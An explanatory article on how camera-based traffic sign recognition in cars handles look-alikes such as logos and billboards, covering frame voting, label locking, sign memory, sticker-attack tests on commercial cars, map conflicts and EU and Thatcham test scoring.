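Suppose a detector mistakes a restaurant logo for a traffic sign in 5 per cent of frames, and the car's camera captures the logo in 20 frames. If one mistake is enough for the system to report a sign, it must reject the logo in all 20 frames to avoid a false report. If the errors are independent between frames, the chance of that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the car reports a false sign about 64 per cent of the time.

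Now suppose the system reports a sign only if it accepts the object in at least three of five frames. The chance of this in one window of five frames is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.0012,

or 0.12 per cent. (The 10 is the number of ways to pick three frames out of five.) Twenty frames contain 16 overlapping windows, and the chance that at least one of them has three acceptances is about 1 per cent.

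Voting also helps with real signs, as long as the detector is right in more than half of the frames. A sign recognised in 80 per cent of frames passes 94 per cent of the votes. A distant sign recognised in only 40 per cent of frames passes 32 per cent, so the car will probably report it later than it would without voting.

Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2014), in *Traffic sign detection for U.S. roads*, provide early evidence that tracking removes false alarms. Their detector raised about nine false alarms per 100 frames for stop signs and about as many for yellow warning signs. The tracker reported a sign only after about three consecutive detections. In video clips with 139 physical signs, it tracked 136 and reported three signs that weren't there.

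Most of the detector's false alarms for these two kinds of sign were objects that resembled signs, so many look-alikes evidently fool a detector only briefly. The size of the improvement is unclear because Møgelmose and colleagues don't say how many single-frame false alarms occurred in those clips. They also left speed limit signs out of the tracking test. American speed limit signs are plain white rectangles, and the detector found fewer than half of them while raising 1.64 false alarms per frame.

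### Errors that survive a vote

The 0.12 per cent figure assumes that frames are independent, but the model receives nearly the same picture in two frames taken a twenty-fifth of a second apart. A patch of leaves that resembles a sign because of motion blur may no longer do so in the next frame, whereas a red disc with a white bar across it looks the same in every frame.

An average acceptance rate of 5 per cent can therefore arise in very different ways. The table shows three, for a hypothetical set of 100 logos with 20 frames of each.

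| How often the detector accepts the logos | False signs if one acceptance is enough | False signs per window if three of five are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every logo in 5% of frames, independently | 64% | 0.12% |
| 4 logos in 80% of frames, the other 96 in about 2% | 34% | 3.8% |
| 5 logos in every frame, the other 95 never | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, voting lets through about 30 times as many false signs as in the first, although the detector makes the same number of single-frame errors. In the last row, voting has no effect, and neither would waiting for more frames. The middle column falls instead, because when errors are concentrated on a few logos, fewer logos are ever accepted.

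A tester who reports only the share of frames with an error can't tell these cases apart. Telling them apart requires video of many different look-alikes.

### How Edge-TSR votes and locks

Mishra and colleagues built Edge-TSR, the recogniser that discards very small detections, to run on a $399 in-car computer. Its detector examines every third frame and marks possible signs without naming them. A classifier then labels each one with one of the 41 classes in INTSD, the set of Indian night images. For each tracked object, the system stores the last five labels and their confidences.

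A label locks when it appears at least three times among those five and its average confidence exceeds 0.6. The system then keeps showing that label even if single frames produce a different one. Another label can replace it only if it also appears three times and its average confidence is more than 0.05 higher. "Unknown" results can't replace a locked label. These rules prevent a few blurred frames from changing a correct label, but they also make a wrong label equally hard to replace.

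The researchers switched off parts of this mechanism to see what each contributed. They measured accuracy as the share of labelled signs in the video frames that the system both located and named correctly.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each frame on its own | 64.8% |
| Voting without locking | 65.2% |
| Locking on the first confident answer, without a vote | 62.6% |
| Voting and locking | 75.3% |

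Locking without a vote did slightly worse than using no memory, because it often kept an early mistake. Voting alone hardly helped. With both locking and voting, the label for an object changed in 0.69 per cent of consecutive frames, compared with 2.23 per cent without locking. Mishra and colleagues point out that a system could give an object the same label in every frame and still be wrong.

Edge-TSR also uses INTSD's advertisement class. If the box around an advertisement is less than 50 pixels wide or high, the system changes the label to "unknown". The researchers reason that such small detections are probably roadside clutter. But the rule applies only after the classifier has chosen "advertisement", so it doesn't catch an advertisement misclassified as a stop sign, which is the error that matters for look-alikes.

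When the researchers added Edge-TSR's tracking, voting and filtering to YOLO-TS, the advertisement rule changed 13.4 per cent of the detector's boxes to "unknown", which the scoring counts as errors. The tracker dropped another 7.4 per cent of the detections, mostly uncertain ones whose tracks it had not yet confirmed. These additions made the reported labels more reliable, raising average precision per class from 58.6 to 67.5 per cent, but they also lost real signs, lowering average recall from 66.9 to 58.0 per cent.

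### From still images to video

Mishra and colleagues also tested three published systems on still images from INTSD and then on video from the same recordings. The scores are mAP@50.

| System | Still images | Video | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-LLTS | 90.0% | 60.5% | 29.5 |
| YOLO-TS | 90.8% | 70.5% | 20.3 |
| LENS-Net | 94.5% | 65.7% | 28.7 |

Edge-TSR scored 73.1 per cent on the video, but the researchers give no still-image score for it, so how much its score fell from still images to video is unknown. LENS-Net was the best of the three on still images, but YOLO-TS overtook it on video.

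Both tests used the same camera and roads, so a change in either can't explain the drop. The main difference is that the video test includes frames with severe glare or blur, which INTSD leaves out. Even the video scores may be too high, because the training images came from the same collection of recordings and may include some of the signs used in the test.

The comparison comes from a single video of dense night-time traffic. Edge-TSR was also tested on three other videos: one in rain, one on dark rural roads, and one showing known signs in unusual forms and signs from outside the 41 classes. Precision and recall in the table are averages over the classes, so a rare sign counts as much as a common one.

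| Video | mAP@50 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Frames with signs | Average sign area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 73.1% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 75.3% | 71% | 13,232 square pixels |
| Rain | 61.2% | 54.1% | 72.7% | 68.6% | 21% | 13,199 |
| Dark rural road | 56.6% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 62.1% | 13% | 4,684 |
| Unfamiliar signs | 59.4% | 24.0% | 28.3% | 37.1% | 43% | 5,499 |

In rain, recall stayed the same while precision fell by 21 points. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to locking, which keeps a label in place when raindrops lower the classifier's confidence. On the dark road, the system missed many signs, but the labels it did give were nearly as precise as in dense traffic. The detector still located many of the unfamiliar signs, but the classifier usually mislabeled them.

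These differences can't be attributed to the conditions alone, because each condition has only one video and the videos differ in other ways. Signs in the dark-road video covered about a third of the area they covered in dense traffic, and small signs are harder to detect in any light. Sign size matters less in the rain comparison, where the signs were almost the same size, but the rain video had signs in far fewer of its frames.

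The number of different signs may be small, too. The dark-road video has 1,127 sign labels, but the annotators labelled each sign again in every frame where it appeared. If each sign stayed in view for two to three seconds at 30 frames a second, those labels would come from fewer than 20 physical signs. A few unusually dirty or badly placed signs could shift the result by several points.

Two errors in these videos illustrate repeated mistakes. In the rain, drops on the lens spread a car's red brake light into a round glow, which the detector marked as a possible sign. The classifier labelled it "unknown", so no false sign appeared. Mishra and colleagues note that smoothing over time can't remove a detection like this, because it recurs from frame to frame. In a worse error, the classifier labelled a large decorative blue board with writing on it as a direction sign, with 89 per cent confidence.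 This was far above the 0.6 needed for locking, so a few more frames of the board would have locked in the wrong label. The researchers don't count how often either kind of error occurs.

They also drove Edge-TSR 26 kilometres through a city and its outskirts in 55 minutes. The system made 10,371 recognition decisions and processed about 16 frames a second. This shows the computer can keep up, but the researchers report no error rate for the drive. At the top speed of 71 km/h, the car travelled about four metres between detections, so collecting three matching labels took at least eight metres. In a few of the fast stretches, a sign left the picture before its label could lock.

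### Cars that remember a sign

Carmakers don't publish how their systems combine frames, but researchers can test for memory from outside. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models sold in the United States. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, then hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds. Afterwards they drove past the place where the sign had stood.

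Three of the four models kept the sign in memory every time. They displayed the speed limit as the car passed the empty spot, even after a minute. One of these models also detects stop signs, and it kept displaying the stop sign until the car had passed the spot. The fourth model, which detects only stop signs, no longer had the sign in memory after 20 seconds. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds of losing it from view.

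Such a memory makes sense for speed limits, because a new limit applies only once the car has passed the sign, and by then the sign is out of the camera's view. But it also means that a brief mistake can last. To see how much difference this makes, divide the approach to a sign into m stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to store a detection. Suppose the car has a chance a_i of accepting a false sign in stretch i. It avoids the error only by rejecting the false sign in every stretch, so the chance that it remembers a false sign is

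1 − (1 − a_1) × (1 − a_2) × … × (1 − a_m).

Hiding a real sign works the other way round. If an attacker has a chance h_i of hiding the sign in stretch i, the car misses it altogether only if the attack works in every stretch. The chance of that is

h_1 × h_2 × … × h_m.

With five stretches and a 50 per cent chance in each, the false sign gets into the car's memory 97 per cent of the time, while the real sign stays hidden only 3 per cent of the time. If the chance per stretch is the same for both, the false sign is at least as likely to get into memory as the real sign is to stay hidden, because the false sign has to succeed only once, while hiding the real sign has to succeed in every stretch.

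The number of stretches is m = d / (v × t), where d is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. A car that can detect a sign from 30 metres, drives at 36 km/h and needs 0.6 seconds to store a detection has five stretches. At 72 km/h it has half as many, so it has fewer chances to detect a false sign, but a real sign is also easier to hide from it.

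The same reasoning applies to an ordinary restaurant logo. If the car has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for a sign in each of five stretches, it stores a false sign 23 per cent of the time. Memory also helps when rain or a lorry hides a real sign for part of the approach, because one clear stretch is enough. Memory therefore acts a bit like a lower threshold, raising recall but lowering precision.

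Both formulas treat the stretches as independent, so they overstate the difference for pictures that fool the car in every stretch or in none. A car may also need several matching frames before it stores anything. The experiment shows only that one second of viewing, which contains many frames, is enough. The 64 per cent figure from the beginning therefore describes a risk of one possible design, and nobody outside these companies knows how closely their cars match that design.

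### What the attack tests on these cars showed

Wang and colleagues also tried to hide signs from the four car models. They used three published methods that cover part of a sign with computed stickers, which they designed on two openly available detectors. They tested each car with every pairing of method and detector for each type of sign it could read, making 30 combinations in all. In 28 of them, the car displayed the correct sign in all three runs. In the other two, the same car model missed a stop sign in all three runs.

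The papers that introduced the three methods had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent on detectors the attackers hadn't used in the design, but the rate on the commercial cars was 6.7 per cent. One explanation is that the earlier papers measured success on single frames, while a car with memory needs to see the sign clearly only once. For one sticker method, Wang and colleagues measured an average success rate of 56.8 per cent per frame across distances up to 30 metres. Using their formula, they calculated that its chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 6.6 per cent, averaged over several speeds and storage times.

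They also used measured frame rates to calculate how often the methods from *Seeing isn't Believing* would hide a real sign or create a false one. On detectors not used in the design, hiding a real sign would succeed 12.4 per cent of the time, and creating a false one 64.2 per cent. On the actual cars, the researchers tested only hiding real signs.

Memory can't fully explain why the cars resisted the attacks. The only model the stickers fooled does remember stop signs, and the model without a memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign. Differences between the detectors, or in how strict each car's voting rule is, must also matter.

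The conditions also favoured the cars. The tests took place on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph. A car that can detect a sign from 50 metres and needs a second to store it has about 22 chances to do so at that speed, but fewer than four at 30 mph. An attack that failed on the roof might therefore have worked more often on a road. Three runs are also very few. An attack that succeeds 63 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of failing three times in a row. Wang and colleagues reply that each run already contains many frames, and that more runs would have changed the light too much for a fair comparison.

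### When the camera and the map disagree

A map gives the system evidence that doesn't come from the camera. If a billboard shows a stop sign on a stretch of road without a junction, the detector may mistake it for a real one in every frame, but a good map can show that a stop sign there is unlikely. But maps go out of date and often miss temporary signs.

Suppose a car's camera system reads "30" at 1,000 places where the map says 50. At 900 of them, there is a new or temporary limit of 30, and at the other 100 the system has misread a look-alike. If the car always uses the map's limit, it avoids all 100 false readings but shows the wrong limit at the 900 real signs. Always using the camera's reading gets those 900 right but lets through all 100 errors. A compromise is to require higher confidence only when the camera's reading differs from the map, but this will still reject some of the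 900 correct readings.

The EU's rules for speed assistance, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), state that a real numerical speed limit sign should always take precedence over other information in the car. They also describe a combination of camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the state of the art. Giving signs priority is sensible for roadworks. However, a convincing look-alike may get the same priority, because the car can only prioritise what its camera identifies as a real sign.

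Auto.cz reports that on a demonstration drive in Prague with developers from the supplier Valeo, the car passed a bus at a stop and read the "100" on its sticker as the speed limit, although the car was in a built-up area. A rule that ignores moving numbers wouldn't have helped, because the bus was standing still. Valeo's Hana Stolařová couldn't explain the error at first. She worked on her laptop for a while, and the error didn't recur on a second drive. According to Auto.cz, early systems often read the numbers on lorries and buses, but this now happens only occasionally.

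Valeo also reduces such errors by concentrating on signs to the right of the road, partly to avoid advertisements and signs that vandals have turned round. But the system has to make exceptions. In Germany, for example, the sign at the end of a town often stands on the left.

Another simple filter rejects speed limits that don't exist in the country. Auto Express suggests this for cars in Britain that displayed limits of 5 and 100 mph. But the filter needs updating whenever the legal limits change. Part of the Czech D3 motorway now has a limit of 150 km/h, and Auto.cz's journalists found that a new Fiat Panda and a new Audi Q7 ignored the signs. The cars' software dated from when the country's highest limit was 130 km/h.

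Cars can still read signs that aren't on any map. The signs on Wang and colleagues' rooftop were temporary, and all four car models displayed the unaltered ones in every run. So these cars accept the camera's reading on its own, at least when no map data contradicts it.

### The European approval test

The regulation distinguishes the speed limit that the car determines to be in force from the legal limit. Testers compare the two using a catalogue of each member state's speed limit signs. The regulation describes speed assistance as a "best-effort" system and leaves the driver responsible for obeying the limit. It lists missing, damaged, manipulated and badly placed signs among the expected difficulties, but not objects that resemble signs.

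According to Auto Express, the test drive covers 250 miles on a variety of roads. The main requirements are that the system shows the correct speed limit for at least 90 per cent of the distance and displays a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign.

A car could do quite badly with look-alikes and still meet the distance requirement. If it misread 25 look-alikes over 250 miles and showed the wrong limit for a mile after each one, it would be wrong for 25 miles and score exactly 90 per cent, provided it made no other mistakes. It would also score well if the route contained no look-alikes.

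Thatcham's road test scored three cars both by distance and at speed limit changes, so its results can also be used to estimate how long errors lasted. The last column gives a rough estimate of how much of the distance to the next change a car got wrong, on average, after it missed a change. This is the share of distance with a wrong limit divided by the share of changes missed, assuming that all the wrong distance followed a missed change and that the stretches between changes were equally long.

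| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes | Part of the stretch with a wrong limit after a missed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | 34% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% | about 12% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% | 17% |

All three cars pass the 90 per cent mark when measured by distance. If the same mark applied at limit changes, as Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani proposes, only the BMW would pass, and narrowly. The rough calculation suggests that cars often correct their errors well before the next change, perhaps when they detect a repeat sign or switch to map data.

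Neither score measures how wrong the displayed number was. Al-Ani told Auto Express that when the Tesla made a mistake, it was usually off by 10 mph, while the BMW was much further off. The BMW was right most often but made larger errors, which could matter more if the car's cruise control also uses the displayed limit.

Using a map doesn't seem to prevent missed changes. Euro NCAP says the hybrid MG ZS combines map data with the camera. Thatcham's car, which may have had the same system, still got a quarter of the changes wrong.

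Neither the approval test nor Thatcham's separates look-alike errors from other errors, because both score a wrong limit the same way whatever caused it. Scoring at limit changes is even less suited to finding look-alikes than scoring by distance, because a look-alike such as a number on a bus can appear anywhere. If the car shows that number as the limit for half a mile and then recovers before the next real change, the error doesn't count.

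A test for look-alikes would have to record each false sign detection separately, with its cause, and count the look-alikes the car passed without a mistake.

### How far a car has to drive without a false alarm

Even 3,000 km of driving without a false alarm shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the average rate is below about one per 1,000 km. This assumes that false alarms occur independently at an average rate of r per kilometre, so the chance of getting none in 3,000 km is e^(−3,000r). That chance falls to 5 per cent when 3,000r is about 3, or r is about 0.001.

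A person who drives 15,000 km a year could then get up to 15 false alarms in that time from a car that had none in testing. To support a bound of one false alarm per 100,000 km, the car would have to drive 300,000 km without one. A single false alarm in the original 3,000 km would raise the bound from 1 to about 1.6 per 1,000 km.

The calculation also assumes that the test route resembles the roads where people will drive the car. Driving the same 30 km loop 100 times covers 3,000 km, but the car sees the same logos and billboards on every lap. A clean result would be strong evidence about that loop but weak evidence about a town with different restaurants. The Tesla that kept braking for one billboard had a weakness that an owner who never took that road would not have discovered.

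Testing on a route with many look-alikes is more efficient. If a car passes 300 different ones without an error, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1 per cent per look-alike. If an ordinary driver passes one look-alike every 10 km, that gives the same upper bound of one false alarm per 1,000 km. The testers could find 300 look-alikes in far less than 3,000 km of city driving, but they would still need to survey how often ordinary drivers pass them and repeat part of the route at night and in the rain.
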